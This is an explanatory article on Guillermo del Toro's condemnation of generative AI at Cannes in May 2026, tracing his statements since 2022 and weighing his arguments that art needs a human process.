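# Guillermo del Toro's Condemnation of AI at Cannes in May 2026

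## What del Toro said at Cannes on 12 May 2026

On 12 May 2026 the Mexican film director Guillermo del Toro attacked artificial intelligence (AI) at the Cannes Film Festival in France, where he was presenting a restored copy of his film *Pan's Labyrinth* (2006). He complained about living in times when people say that resistance is useless and that an "app" can make art. Separately, he ended a short speech after the film with a two-word dismissal of AI. He objects mainly to generative AI, software that produces new images, video, sound or text from patterns learned from a large body of existing work.

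Del Toro makes fantasy and horror films, among them *Hellboy*, *Pacific Rim* and *Frankenstein* (2025), and has won three Oscars. According to Access Hollywood's *‘Pan’s Labyrinth’ Celebrates 20th Anniversary at Cannes Film Festival*, two are for *The Shape of Water* (2017) and one is for his animated *Pinocchio* (2022). The article also mistakenly credits him with a screenplay Oscar for *Pan's Labyrinth*. That film won three Oscars, for cinematography, art direction and make-up, but none went to him. *Frankenstein* also won three, in March 2026, for production design, costume design, and make-up and hairstyling. *Frankenstein and KPop Demon Hunters Are Officially Oscar-Winning Films* (Saaf-Welsh, 2026) names the six winners, who are designers and make-up artists and do not include del Toro.

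### The film and its return

*Pan's Labyrinth* is set in Spain in 1944, under the Franco dictatorship. A girl called Ofelia and her pregnant mother have come to live with Ofelia's stepfather, Captain Vidal, an officer hunting the last rebels in the local forest. A faun tells Ofelia that she is a lost princess and sets her three dangerous tasks to prove it, while her mother falls ill and Vidal tortures and kills people.

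The film premiered at Cannes in 2006, late in the festival, when many journalists had already gone home. The audience gave it a 22-minute standing ovation, still the festival's record. Del Toro was tense and did not know what to do with the praise. His friend and co-producer Alfonso Cuarón turned to him and said, "Let it in," del Toro recalled in *Guillermo del Toro returns to Cannes years after 22-minute ovation* (2026).

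Twenty years later the film returned in Cannes Classics, the festival's section for restored older films. Festival de Cannes' *Cannes Classics 2026* (2026) describes the section as a showcase for the preservation work of production companies, rights holders and film archives. Screen Daily counted 22 features in the 2026 line-up. *Pan's Labyrinth* had the most prominent place, the pre-opening slot, and screened on the first day before the opening ceremony and the official opening film.

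The film returned for its anniversary, but also for a commercial reason. An old licence had lapsed, and del Toro told Anthony D'Alessandro, of the trade publication Deadline, that he now owns the film and can look after it for the rest of his life. A new American distributor, Cineverse, had set a cinema re-release for 9 October, in 3D and 2D. The copy shown at Cannes was a high-resolution 4K digital restoration made from the original 35mm negative.

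### The two remarks

TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026) gives the fullest wording of the complaint about apps. Del Toro said that the times had made the film "more pertinent than ever", because "they tell us everything is useless to resist" and "that art can be done with a fucking app". He did not say who "they" were or mention AI by name here. TheWrap took the remark to be at least partly about AI, which is a safe reading given everything else he has said on the subject.

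He then said that, like his heroine Ofelia, he believes there is hope "if we can just leave a mark". He said people can give themselves to love or to fear, and should "never, never, never give to fear". Most of this is about politics. When D'Alessandro asked him about fascism at the festival, he recalled that people had told him during the making of the film that fascists were no longer around, and that he had answered, "Give them time." In the speech, he mentioned the app as one more thing that people are told they must accept.

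Ofelia is an odd choice for a message of hope, because she dies. Distributors had asked del Toro to spare her, shoot in English and remove the violence, and he refused all three requests. So "leaving a mark" is a much more modest goal than winning. Del Toro said artists should not give up just because someone has told them the matter is settled, but he did not predict that they would defeat generative AI or even slow it down.

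The second remark is much shorter, and del Toro gave no argument for it. Chaz Ebert (2026), publisher of the review site RogerEbert.com, included it in the transcript of her video report on the festival's first day. Del Toro, visibly moved by the audience's response to the film, called *Pan's Labyrinth* a parable and a lullaby for times when one is down. He said that cinema had saved his life a few times and that he hoped the film would connect with people in that way. He finished, "And this is what art does for us. And fuck A.I." He was thanking the audience and had just said what he thinks art is for, and he dismissed AI as something that does not do this.

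The order of events is less certain than the wording. Ebert puts the two words after the film, and no other account contradicts her. The timing of the "app" passage is less clear. TheWrap's *Cannes* and Access Hollywood both place it after the screening. *Cannes* also places there del Toro's remark that *Pan's Labyrinth* was the second-worst experience of his career (*Mimic* was the worst). But TheWrap's *Cannes Day 1* (2026) puts that remark in his introduction, before the film, and quotes the lines about Ofelia in the same item. *Max Borg’s Cannes 2026 Diary* (Borg, 2026) also suggests that the passage may have come before the film, because it reports that del Toro used his introduction to stress that the film had lost none of its relevance, which is the theme of the passage. AP's *The Cannes Film Festival has started* (2026) gives the day but not the time.

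The passage about apps seems slightly more likely to come from the introduction, because Ebert's transcript of the speech after the film reads as complete and doesn't mention apps. But her excerpt from the introduction doesn't include the passage either, so this is a guess. If it is right, two hours of film separated the complaint from the dismissal, so they were not a single outburst.

Some coverage added a third phrase, that del Toro would "rather die" than use generative AI in his films. He said this in an October 2025 interview, not at Cannes. TheWrap correctly dated it to the year before the festival, but *当戛纳大骂AI之际，中国影视公司正在驯化这个洪水猛兽*, a column on Cannes and Chinese studios' use of AI by the Chinese entertainment account 影视风向标 (2026), placed it in interviews after the screening.

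No source shows that del Toro was answering the actor Demi Moore when he used the phrase "useless to resist". Moore, a member of the festival's jury, had told reporters the same day that fighting AI is "a battle that we will lose". TheWrap covered both remarks in its round-up of the day without linking them, and DW's *Cannes moments* lists them as separate items. Del Toro may not have known what Moore had said, because she spoke at a press conference on Tuesday afternoon, according to Screen Daily, and the screening also came before that evening's ceremony. He hardly needed her remark as a prompt, since by TheWrap's account he had already used the same two words about AI in public several times.

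### What the audience applauded

D'Alessandro reports that the audience gave the film a standing ovation, which Deadline timed at around five minutes, and adds that most films in the main competition would be lucky to get as much. Tanya Fedak, in the Variety report *Guillermo del Toro said ‘Absolutely No Goddamn AI’ in ‘Pan’s Labyrinth’*, also describes several minutes of applause for the restoration.

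Evidence about the audience's response to the two words is weaker. Applause is plausible, but a standing ovation for the remark is unproven. The Indian broadcaster NDTV wrote that the crowd responded with both, but its article consists largely of interviews with Indian musicians and actors and gives no sign that the writer was in the room. According to Ebert, the audience responded to the film before del Toro spoke, so NDTV may have mistaken an ovation for the film for one for the remark. 影视风向标 reports that the two words drew forty seconds of applause and that the festival's director, Thierry Frémaux, called them the first political statement of that year's Cannes. It cites no source for either claim, and it misplaces the "rather die" interview, so it is not reliable enough to establish these details alone. Frémaux had also just told the press that he would not put his office at the service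 of his political opinions, which is another reason to doubt the comment attributed to him.

Even a well-documented ovation would show little about attitudes to AI. The audience had chosen to spend the afternoon with a twenty-year-old fantasy film and its director. They were clapping for him, for the film, for Ivana Baquero (who played Ofelia at eleven and had come back for the screening), and perhaps for what he said about AI, and there is no way to tell how much of the applause was for each. At most, it shows that hostility to AI was welcome in front of that audience. It doesn't show how many people there would refuse to work with the technology, or what the film industry or ticket buyers think.

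The rest of the festival gives good reason for caution. Frémaux had declared the day before that Cannes stood with artists, screenwriters, actors and voice actors. Nova News' *Cannes Film Festival opens without Hollywood studios* (2026) reports that the festival announced a multi-year sponsorship deal that same day with Meta, the social media company and a large investor in AI. On the evening of del Toro's screening, the director Peter Jackson received an honorary award and a long standing ovation, and a day later he called AI "just a special effect". AP (2026) found the tone at Cannes softening towards AI "in many quarters". The film that received the longest ovation in the festival's history did not win the main prize in 2006.

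### What generative AI is

"App" is a loose word for what del Toro was attacking. He was calmer and somewhat more exact in his interview with D'Alessandro, where he said, "I don't think art is generated. Art is created." He added that tools do advance, but people have to present them as tools. Whether software is only a tool depends a good deal on what it does, and the film industry uses "AI" for several different things.

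A generative system starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers that produces nonsense. Engineers then train it on existing pictures, films, recordings or writing, called training data. Image and video systems commonly use a method called diffusion. Engineers cover a picture with random specks and have the system estimate which specks they added. When the estimate is off, a program adjusts the numbers to make the next one slightly better. After an enormous number of these corrections on captioned pictures, the system can remove specks in a way that fits a written description. When a user types "a pale monster at a banquet table", the system starts with only specks, with no picture underneath, and removes them in steps until an image forms. Video systems process many frames together so that a face stays the same from one second to the next. Text systems learn to predict the next word,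 or piece of a word, in existing writing, and then write by making such predictions repeatedly.

After training, the system contains the numbers, not the pictures, so it doesn't cut and paste, although it can sometimes reproduce a picture from its training data quite closely. The user decides what to ask for and which result to keep, and can exert more control with sketches, reference images and repeated corrections. Otherwise, nobody decides how long the monster's fingers are or where its shadow falls, and the system fills in those details from patterns in other people's work.

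Computer-generated imagery, or CGI, has a confusingly similar name but is much older. Artists build a digital object, paint its surface, give it joints, and set up lights and a virtual camera. The computer then calculates how the object would look from that camera, but people decide the design, including details such as the length of a creature's fingers. Del Toro plainly doesn't object to using computers, since *Pan's Labyrinth* itself mixes digital effects with practical effects, the sets, puppets, make-up and models that a crew physically builds and films. Its most famous monster, the Pale Man, has eyes in the palms of his hands. According to Access Hollywood, the actor Doug Jones played him with oval pieces of green screen stuck to his palms. This is a standard way to mark where effects artists will add something later.

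Assistive AI is the industry's term for AI that helps with a bounded task and does not originate the work, such as matching an actor's lips to dubbed speech. Scott Mann, whom AP interviewed at Cannes, runs Flawless, a company that specialises in such programs for post-production, the stage after filming. The difference between assistive and generative AI depends more on the job than on the technology. A program that redraws a mouth to fit new words also produces images from learned patterns, but it changes only a small area and supports a performance that an actor has already given. "Assistive" also sounds friendlier, which gives companies that sell the software an obvious reason to prefer it.

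The 3D version of *Pan's Labyrinth* is a borderline case. The crew shot the film in 2D, so converting it means deciding how far away every object in every shot is, making a second view for the other eye, and painting in whatever the shift in viewpoint uncovers. Software can estimate the distances and fill the gaps. By the trade's definition, that would be assistive AI, since the software would be working on an existing film rather than inventing one. But Fedak reports that at Comic-Con in San Diego in July 2026, del Toro said his instruction had been "Absolutely no goddamn AI" and that his team had done every element by hand: "A human made a decision of depth." That rule is stricter than the one he gave D'Alessandro in May, when he acknowledged that tools advance.

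## What del Toro has said about AI since 2022

In December 2022, del Toro talked about AI much more mildly than he did at Cannes. He was promoting *Pinocchio*, a stop-motion film that his crew shot over more than 1,000 days. An interviewer from the entertainment site Decider asked whether he had been following the complaint that AI art steals from artists and cuts them out of the process, and how he felt about it. The Mary Sue's *One of Film’s Most Beloved Directors* reprints the question and his answer.

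Del Toro said that art is an expression of the soul and that he loves art made by humans. He was not interested in "an illustration made by machines and the extrapolation of information". The illustrator Dave McKean had told him that his greatest hope was that AI cannot draw. It can interpolate, or fill in between things it already has, he said, but it can never "capture a feeling". If the conversation were about film, del Toro said, "it would hurt deeply", and he would call it "an insult to life itself", as the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki had.

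The interviewer had asked about theft and lost work, but del Toro talked about feeling. He did not say whether the companies should have asked artists for permission. His answer suggests that he would have objected even if every artist in the training data had agreed and been paid, because a machine would still have made the illustration.

He also kept his harshest words for AI in film, which he treated as hypothetical. AI illustration didn't interest him, but AI in film would hurt. Niche Gamer wrote that del Toro, when asked about AI art and animation, had said "It's an insult to life itself", which omits both the "if" and the attribution to Miyazaki. Geek Vibes Nation printed the sentence with its "if". The case was already becoming less hypothetical, though, because people were using AI to make music videos, as The Mary Sue noted at the time.

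### What Miyazaki was reacting to

Miyazaki, the director of *Spirited Away*, said the words in a 2016 documentary series about his work, after programmers showed him a zombie-like creature that AI had animated and suggested using it in a video game. He told them about a friend with a severe physical disability. According to Far Out's *Guillermo del Toro echoes Hayao Miyazaki in damnation of AI animation*, he said that whoever makes such things "has no idea what pain is whatsoever". He added that they could go ahead if they really wanted to make creepy stuff, but that he would never use the technology in his own work and felt strongly that it was an insult to life.

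He learned only afterward that the programmers hoped to build a machine that draws the way people do. He replied that humans were "losing faith in ourselves".

Miyazaki originally meant that the zombie was an insult mostly to people in pain, whose bodies it seemed to mock. He clearly disliked the drawing machine too, and he rejected the technology as a whole, so del Toro did not borrow the phrase unfairly. But quoting it as Miyazaki's verdict on today's image generators is a stretch, because he was talking about the zombie, years before those programs worked well.

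### "Natural stupidity"

In 2023 del Toro mostly joked about AI. At the Annecy animation festival in France that June, he told people who were scared of it to "be afraid of stupidity", saying that all intelligence is artificial and stupidity is completely natural. Euronews' *Guillermo del Toro on AI* (2024) later described this as a warning about corporate stupidity, but the words it quotes do not mention companies. He repeated the joke that year in Portland, Oregon, where he went on to praise people entering art despite the hardships, according to Far Out's *Guillermo del Toro is scared of “natural stupidity”, not AI*. He seems to have wanted to keep newcomers from being scared off.

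Del Toro repeated the joke at the Toronto International Film Festival in September 2023. Rajput (2023), in *Guillermo del Toro on "autobiographical" art of Ghibli and Disney animation*, gives the fullest wording. Del Toro was explaining how personal animation can be. He said that Miyazaki still draws his storyboards by hand and has some digital assistance with "this or that", "but to me those are tools". He then said that when people ask whether he is worried about AI, he tells them he is more worried about natural stupidity. This version is easy to misread because he had just used the word "tools", which referred to Miyazaki's digital assistance.

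The tools in that passage are the digital aids in Miyazaki's studio. Del Toro did not call AI "just a tool", and anyone who credits him with the phrase has probably merged two neighbouring sentences. The confusion may also come from Far Out's article on the Portland talk, which puts his joke next to the director Christopher Nolan's view that AI is a tool.

His comments about AI films in Toronto were dismissive in a different way. He said that if anyone wants them, "let them get it with ease", because he doesn't care about people who want something quick and bad. Screen Daily's *Guillermo del Toro addresses AI fears at TIFF* has "let them get them immediately", which means the same thing. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike that month, partly over AI, so this was a remarkably relaxed comment from a director. In 2024 he was still mocking the technology rather than denouncing it, saying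 in London that it could make "semi-compelling screensavers".

### *Frankenstein* and the swearing

By the summer of 2025 del Toro was promoting *Frankenstein*, his film of Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a scientist who makes a living creature and cannot control what follows. At the Venice Film Festival on 30 August, a journalist asked whether the film was a metaphor for AI and whether people should be careful with the technology, according to The Latino Slant. "It's not intended as a metaphor for that," he said, as The Independent reported. He talked instead about a "time of terror and intimidation" and the right of people to remain imperfect. He also told the press that AI had not been on his mind when he wrote the script. Tuoi Tre News' *Del Toro's 'Frankenstein' shuns horror for humanity at Venice* (2025) reports that he repeated his old joke about natural stupidity, adding that it is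 "much more abundant".

Del Toro was much angrier six weeks later, when he introduced *Frankenstein* to a packed cinema at the Lumière festival in Lyon on 15 October 2025. Mouriquand (2025), in *Lumière Film Festival*, reports that he complained of dangerous times, when people are ashamed of their emotions and are told that art is unimportant and that an app can make it. He repeated the line about apps at Cannes seven months later. "When they rob us of art and emotion," he went on in Lyon, "that leads us towards the aesthetics of fascism." He described the film's real sets and painstaking miniatures, called it an opera "made by humans for humans", and finished by telling AI to go fuck itself. Mouriquand, who clearly agreed with him, heard applause after the line about apps and "thunderous applause" at the end.

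The first use of the shorter version, the two words he used at Cannes, is harder to trace. On 18 October 2025, Netflix Junkie's *F--- AI* (2025) described viral clips of him shouting it to cheers at a *Frankenstein* screening, but did not give the place or date of the screening. Pajiba's *Guillermo del Toro Compares His Victor Frankenstein to Tech Bros* (2025) reproduces a social media post, also dated 18 October, that credits Vanity Fair. Netflix Junkie treats Lyon as a separate occasion, so there was probably another screening.

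Del Toro's remark at the Gotham Awards in New York on 1 December 2025 is better documented. He was accepting a tribute to *Frankenstein* with its stars Oscar Isaac and Jacob Elordi. TheWrap's *Guillermo del Toro Declares ‘F–k AI’ During Gotham Awards Acceptance Speech* (2025) quotes him thanking the designers, builders, make-up and wardrobe teams, cinematographers, composers and editors before adding, "I would like to extend our gratitude and say: Fuck AI." The audience laughed and clapped. At Cannes he also gave thanks before saying the two words, but for the Gotham speech a report links the applause to the remark itself.

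### The NPR interview

Between Lyon and the Gothams, del Toro discussed AI on NPR's *Fresh Air*. The interviewer suggested that the creature in *Frankenstein* resembles AI because man creates it, and it then lives on its own and can destroy man without understanding what it is doing. Asked whether AI had informed the film, del Toro answered, "It did and it didn't," according to TechRepublic's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro Prefers Death to Using Generative AI* (2025). He said natural stupidity concerned him more, but he wanted Victor Frankenstein's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros". Victor, he said, is "kind of blind" and makes something without considering the consequences.

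This is mostly consistent with what del Toro said at Venice. The interviewer had compared AI to the creature, and del Toro moved the comparison to Victor, the creature's maker. The creature is sympathetic in his film, so using it to represent AI would lead the audience to pity software. His statement that AI was not on his mind during the writing is still somewhat at odds with his statement that he wanted Victor to resemble tech bros. Perhaps he was thinking about tech bros before he was thinking about AI, or he added the resemblance later, through the performance.

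In the same interview, in the NPR text that Michigan Public carries as *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says 'I'd rather die' than use generative AI*, del Toro says that he is not interested in AI, "particularly generative AI", and never will be. He was 61 and hoped to remain uninterested in using it "until I croak". He then recalled replying "I'd rather die" to an email that asked for his stance on AI. The reply is usually summarized as saying that he would rather die than use generative AI, which is fair given what he had just said about using it. But he was repeating a quip about his own work, and he did not propose that others follow him or that governments ban anything.

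In a less famous part of the answer, del Toro said that ones and zeros get the information but not "the alchemy of emotion, spirituality, and feeling". He added, "I'm not saying it's impossible to replicate," but argued that people already have a supply of it in the next generation of children, and said he would love to see a generation raise its kids properly for once. In 2022 he had said that AI could never capture a feeling, but three years later he no longer ruled it out.

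### From dismissal to politics

On 4 January 2026 del Toro received a directing award at a Variety brunch during the Palm Springs festival in California. PinkNews' *Guillermo del Toro says AI art is a ‘prelude to fascism’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the prelude to fascism is people telling you that "art is not important". The headline is slightly wrong, because he mentioned the app that can supposedly make art in the next sentence, as an example of the same contempt. In Dark Horizons' version of the quotation, which makes more sense, he then asked why "they" want art so badly if it is so easy and unimportant. He answered that they think they can "debase everything that makes us a little better".

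This argument is weak. A company may want cheap pictures because pictures sell things, without wishing to debase anybody. The first half is better, since people who thought art was worthless would not spend so much money imitating it.

His speech in Los Angeles on 15 June 2026, a month after Cannes, was broader still. The Future of the Force's *BFI America Celebrates Guillermo del Toro's BFI Fellowship* (2026) records that the American arm of the British Film Institute (BFI) held a dinner to celebrate the Fellowship he had received in London in May. He told the guests that people were "on the verge of image illiteracy", and of cinema illiteracy too. He said people hear that machines can generate images, but an image exists to connect people and make them feel beauty, not "just to be there". Geo News (2026) quotes him calling the pact between man and image sacred.

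He doesn't define "image illiteracy" in any of the reports, but the rest of the evening gives some idea of what he meant. He described himself as a "gate-holder" for what he called the church of cinema, and said that an old film is always present for someone seeing it for the first time. As a teenager in Guadalajara, he wrote to the BFI asking for film prints to show at his cinema club. By literacy he probably means knowing films and being able to feel what an image is doing, and the danger is that people will lose this when images are plentiful and made by nobody in particular. If so, this concern about viewers was new, since his earlier complaint was mainly that machine images lack something.

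News reports linked del Toro's warning to corporate consolidation and political polarisation, with better evidence for the link to polarisation. Prokerala's *Guillermo del Toro speaks up on AI and threats to creative freedom* (2026), an agency report based on Variety's, says the industry has faced AI and "the forces of business consolidation", but does not attribute the point about consolidation to del Toro. The News International's *Guillermo del Toro issues stark warning to Hollywood* (2026) does attribute it to him, but does not quote him on the subject and may have turned background into a statement. Prokerala paraphrases him as saying that polarisation threatens creative freedom around the world, and quotes him on art's power to bring people together: "we are in a time when that is in danger".

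An attack on big companies would have been awkward in that room, because Ted Sarandos, co-head of Netflix, introduced del Toro, and Netflix has paid for his recent films. Ruimy (2026), in *Guillermo del Toro Warns AI Is Leading Us Toward “Cinema Illiteracy”*, puts their budgets at more than $100 million each and contrasts him with Roger Avary, a filmmaker who can't afford to work on that scale and has turned to AI for his coming projects. Avary called del Toro's comments the "last ditch of a desperate critic". Ruimy also complains that del Toro's recent films are so glossy and full of CGI that AI could almost have made them. That is a matter of taste and doesn't address who made the decisions. The point about money is harder to dismiss. Del Toro can afford hand-built sets, but he also helps newcomers into the industry, and he has to reckon with those who say AI is their only way in.

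Del Toro discussed AI again that summer, at Comic-Con in July and then in answers on Reddit. *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose When Using AI* (Lang, 2026) covered the Reddit answers on 10 September. They appear to be his latest detailed statement on AI, and came a month before the re-release of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

### Whether he changed his mind

Del Toro's preference for handmade art has hardly changed. He told Decider that he loved art made by humans, and told Annecy that he loved "things that look handmade". BFI's *Guillermo del Toro’s advice for young filmmakers* reports that he told film students in 2026 that a thing becomes more of "an object of art" as more human hands touch it. He was often promoting a handmade film when he spoke, and "made by humans for humans" is a good slogan for one, so he had something to gain from saying this. But the preference is much older than the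 publicity, as he spent over a decade as a make-up effects designer.

His tone changed fairly abruptly in October 2025. Until then he had mostly talked about AI when someone asked him or when he was recalling such questions. From Lyon onwards he brought it up himself, on stage, to audiences who had come for something else. He also began swearing at AI itself, whereas he had previously sworn at people who want quick films. Part of the reason may be that by 2025 people were widely discussing AI in film, which he had said in 2022 would hurt him.

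Del Toro's joke that he fears natural stupidity more than AI is compatible with despising AI. He evidently thought so himself, because he made the joke to NPR in the same interview in which he said "I'd rather die". He may have changed the joke by the BFI dinner, where Prokerala and Geo News both report that he called AI a form of natural stupidity. He had always contrasted the two before. Both outlets quote only the words "natural stupidity", though, so a reporter may have garbled the old line.

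Del Toro would have trouble repeating his other Toronto remark, "Let them get it with ease." It treats AI films as a bad product for people with bad taste, which other people can ignore. Someone who believes that the world is close to cinema illiteracy, or that contempt for art prepares the way for fascism, can't be so indifferent to what everyone else is watching. At the BFI dinner he was alarmed about what happens to the audience, and he couldn't explain that alarm by saying that he only objects to being told such films are art and that buyers may please themselves.

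## Del Toro's argument that art needs a human process

Del Toro has made his case against generative AI in pieces, at a talk in London in 2024, in an interview just before the *Pan's Labyrinth* screening at Cannes, on a Comic-Con panel in July 2026 and on Reddit that September. Together they contain four arguments, none of them about theft: artists find their best ideas during slow work, beginners learn a craft by doing it, a work is worth what people would risk for it, and viewers can sense effort and accident.

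### The Pale Man's face

In Reddit answers reproduced in Cartoon Brew's *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose To AI*, del Toro explained his point about slow work by describing how he arrived at the Pale Man. His team first sculpted the monster as an old man with a face. Del Toro then saw a photograph of a manta ray and, at another time within a week or a month, the poster for *Phantasm*, Don Coscarelli's 1979 horror film. The combination made him say, "Take out the face." That left a head without eyes, and he decided to put them on the hands. He spent a month or two living with the idea of the creature.

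Del Toro removed the monster's face because of two pictures he happened to see. This created a new problem, which he solved by putting eyes in its palms. He couldn't have asked for the finished monster at the start because he didn't yet know that he wanted it.

The argument therefore depends on two premises. The first is that some of the best ideas are responses to an earlier version of the same work, so the artist can't describe them in advance. The second is that an artist who gets a finished-looking picture within seconds is unlikely to work on it long enough to have those ideas. "AI can get you to the middle really fast," del Toro wrote, but "there's a dialectic with the process that gets you to that top 10%". By "dialectic" he seems to mean the back-and-forth between an artist and an unfinished work. The old man with a face was presumably the middle. He would have been adequate, and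 many films would have kept him.

The ten per cent is a figure of speech, and del Toro told the story twenty years after the event. BFI reports that at a 2026 masterclass for film students, he traced the eyes to stigmata, the wounds of Christ, and to his Catholic upbringing in Guadalajara. Both accounts can be true, and an extra influence fits his claim that the process isn't linear. But people remember the origins of their ideas selectively, so the story is better evidence of how he thinks about design than of exactly what happened in the workshop.

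The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood made a similar argument in *The Principles of Art* (1938). He thought that a craftsman, such as a joiner making a table, knows what he is going to make before he starts, while an artist begins with a feeling he can't yet identify and finds out what it is by expressing it. By that standard, someone who types a full description and accepts the first result is doing craft at best. But Collingwood also thought that a composer could finish a tune entirely in his head, so his theory supports only the idea that artists discover things as they work, not del Toro's attachment to clay and paint.

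### Working slowly with AI

An artist using AI could also generate the old man with a face, pin the picture to the wall for two months, see the manta ray and ask the program to remove the face. Del Toro's own role even looks a little like prompting, since by his account he gave an instruction at each step, first to take out the face and then to put the eyes on the hands.

Unlike someone using a program, del Toro was talking to people. A sculptor who has spent weeks on a head has opinions about it, and may argue or find something in the clay that nobody asked for. Tearing off a finished face also wastes work, so a director has to be fairly sure before asking for it. A program makes the change at once and wastes almost no work. That is convenient, but it removes much of the resistance that makes the back-and-forth useful.

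*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025), which opposes copyright for AI outputs, argues that even sophisticated prompting does not make someone an author, because the system takes an active part in producing the result. Taken alone, this argument could also be used against film directors' claim to authorship, since they too give instructions and let others produce the result. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) notes that the idea of the lone genius still shapes who gets credit for art, although much of it is collaborative. Del Toro has a decent answer, because his rule about human hands doesn't require them to be his own, and a person still makes the decisions he leaves to a sculptor.

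*Creating a digital poet* (2026) gives one careful example of slow work with AI. People steered a system's poetry through constraints, critique, selection and sequencing, and a consistent voice emerged. Trained readers did no better than chance at telling its poems from human ones. This is evidence against any claim that AI rules out a long back-and-forth. It is much weaker evidence about the top tenth, since a poem can pass for human without being any good.

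A songwriter's account in ThePrint fits del Toro's argument better, but only superficially. Working with AI music programs in the spring of 2025, the songwriter found it "quite simple" to produce one or two good songs. Making a 14-song album that sounded like the same band was harder, mainly because the singer's voice and the style kept changing. That inconsistency was a fault of the software, which developers can fix, and has little to do with ideas that arise only through long work.

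The discovery argument fails as a proof that nobody can make good art with AI. It works better as a warning about what people will do in practice. According to TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026), much of the new interest at the festival was in making films more economically viable. A producer who bought the software to save money and has a convincing monster on the first morning will be reluctant to pay for two more months of studying it. An independent artist with no deadline could resist that pressure, and del Toro gives no reason why that artist should refuse the tool.

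### Permutations and inventions

Del Toro also makes the stronger claim that AI can't invent at all. He called it a very fast engine for "semi-sentient permutations of things that are already done", whereas he described creation as "things that have never been done" coming into existence.

Del Toro's own monster, the Pale Man, fits this definition poorly because he made it from an old man, a fish, a film poster and perhaps a Catholic image of holy wounds, all of which already existed. The eyes in its palms also had a precedent. In 1776, the Japanese artist Toriyama Sekien drew Tenome, a ghostly blind man with eyes in his hands. Del Toro is generally open about his influences. In the same Reddit answers, he names the fairy-tale illustrators Arthur Rackham, Edmund Dulac and John Bauer as models, and compares the giant monsters of *Pacific Rim* to alebrijes, the brightly painted creatures of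 Mexican folk art. He also reuses his own ideas. His Angel of Death, in the second *Hellboy* film, has eyes on its wings instead of its face.

Del Toro evidently anticipated the objection, because he said that the manta ray and the poster were not permutations in an equation but "alchemy". That names the difference without explaining it. A better explanation is that somebody had a reason to pick this combination. A program can put eyes on hands, knees or teapots. Del Toro chose hands, and if the masterclass account is right, he did so because his childhood gave meaning to the image of a saint's wounds on a creature that eats children.

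*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship and human control, concedes that AI outputs already meet various traditional criteria for works of art, then asks why anyone should still call such a work "someone's". If the answer is that someone chose it for reasons of their own, del Toro can still distinguish himself from the engine. But he must then give the same credit to a person who looks through a thousand generated monsters and picks one for an equally good reason.

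The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman makes a more cautious version of the claim in *Angine de Poitrine*, an essay about a band of that name. He suggests that weirdness may be humanity's greatest asset against AI. That advantage may shrink as the programs improve, but his version doesn't disqualify most human art the way "never been done" does.

### The apprentices

After discussing the Pale Man on Reddit, del Toro gave a second reason, "the loss of the apprenticeship that one has as an artist". He added that an artist is never a master and always an apprentice. At Comic-Con two months earlier, he had applied this point to a whole craft, saying that he was protecting "a lineage of art" and asking what could justify cutting a generation off from learning, and so from the rest of a medium's history.

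The argument is roughly that people learn to sculpt, animate or paint by doing the dull parts of a job near someone who already does it well. Those parts are also the easiest to hand to a machine. If studios do that, they save money now and still have their experts, but fewer beginners become experts, and in thirty years there may be no experts left to teach beginners. A good manual won't fully replace them, because much of what a make-up artist knows is physical skill.

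This is the best of his four arguments. It becomes stronger as AI images improve, because a studio has less reason to train anyone when the machine's work is good. It also explains why one artist's choice may matter to others, which the argument about discovery doesn't. A director who uses AI patiently and well may still be removing the job in which the next director would have learned.

Del Toro's career supports this argument. He could not find special-effects make-up artists in Mexico, so he studied under the American Dick Smith, an Oscar winner. But his career also shows that a craft can survive with few people, since one teacher abroad was enough to pass it to him. Stop-motion animation lost most of its work in effects films to CGI in the 1990s, yet enough of the craft survived for him to make *Pinocchio*. A craft may therefore lose many of its practitioners without dying out. Del Toro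 offered no evidence of how many beginners have already lost their training, which the argument most needs.

He also said at Comic-Con that the matter is "not about who gets the job". He probably meant that he wants the craft to continue, and that jobs matter because they keep it going. Most apprentices learn on the job, and very few people can afford to practise prosthetics unpaid for ten years. A studio could satisfy a complaint about lost wages by paying the people it replaced, but this would not address his concern, because the payment would not teach anybody to sculpt.

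### The 3D conversion

The 3D version of *Pan's Labyrinth* prompted these remarks, and del Toro applied his rule to it. Fedak reports that he told the Comic-Con audience he could do the conversion quickly or do it well, and "I chose good". *Guillermo del Toro rules out AI for Pan’s Labyrinth 3D re-release* adds that doing without AI was also "much more expensive", to which he responded, "I don't care."

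Depth is an artistic choice. Someone has to decide how far the Pale Man's hands reach towards the audience and how far the forest recedes behind Ofelia, and a careless choice can make a person look like a cardboard cut-out. It is reasonable to want a human to make these decisions. But del Toro's ban also covered filling gaps, such as a newly exposed strip of wall behind an actor's shoulder, which few viewers will look at. A person could set the depth of each shot and let a program do the rest, so his argument for human decisions supports a looser rule than the one he imposed.

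The point about discovery doesn't help much either, because the team was converting a film that del Toro had finished twenty years before. Apprenticeship is a better defence, because beginners learn to look closely by doing tedious work like painting strips of wall. It would be stronger if del Toro had said that beginners did the work.

### What people would risk

In September 2024, del Toro answered questions at BFI Southbank in London after a screening of *Pinocchio*, his film about a woodcarver whose son has died. He said AI had shown that it could make "semi-compelling screensavers", and essentially nothing more. According to The Playlist's *Guillermo Del Toro Says A.I. Can’t Create Art*, he also said the value of art lies in "how much would you risk to be in its presence", not in what it costs or how little effort it takes. He asked how much people would pay for those screensavers, and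 whether the screensavers would make them cry because they had lost a son or a mother, or had misspent their youth. "Fuck no," he answered.

Part of del Toro's argument is plainly right. He separates the value of a work from the efficiency of making it, and people who promote AI films often confuse the two. A company that says its software can make a film for half the price is describing an advantage to the producer. The viewer pays for a ticket and gives up two hours either way, and a cheap film that doesn't move her wastes both.

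The rest of del Toro's argument depends on a guess about audiences. He was judging the short clips of 2024, and video systems have improved a great deal since then. If a bereaved father cries at an AI film next year, the film is worth something by del Toro's own test. He could reply that the father has made a mistake, but that would mean tears were never his test. He also asks how much people would pay just after saying that value has nothing to do with cost, which is strange.

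The argument is stronger if the maker also takes a risk. Del Toro risked a lot to make *Pan's Labyrinth*. He told AP that he was turning down offers from Marvel so he could make "the movie no one wanted to finance", and that a major backer pulled out just after he had moved his family to Spain for the shoot. The film cost $19.5 million, so he did not then need budgets as large as those of his recent Netflix films, although few newcomers could raise even that much.

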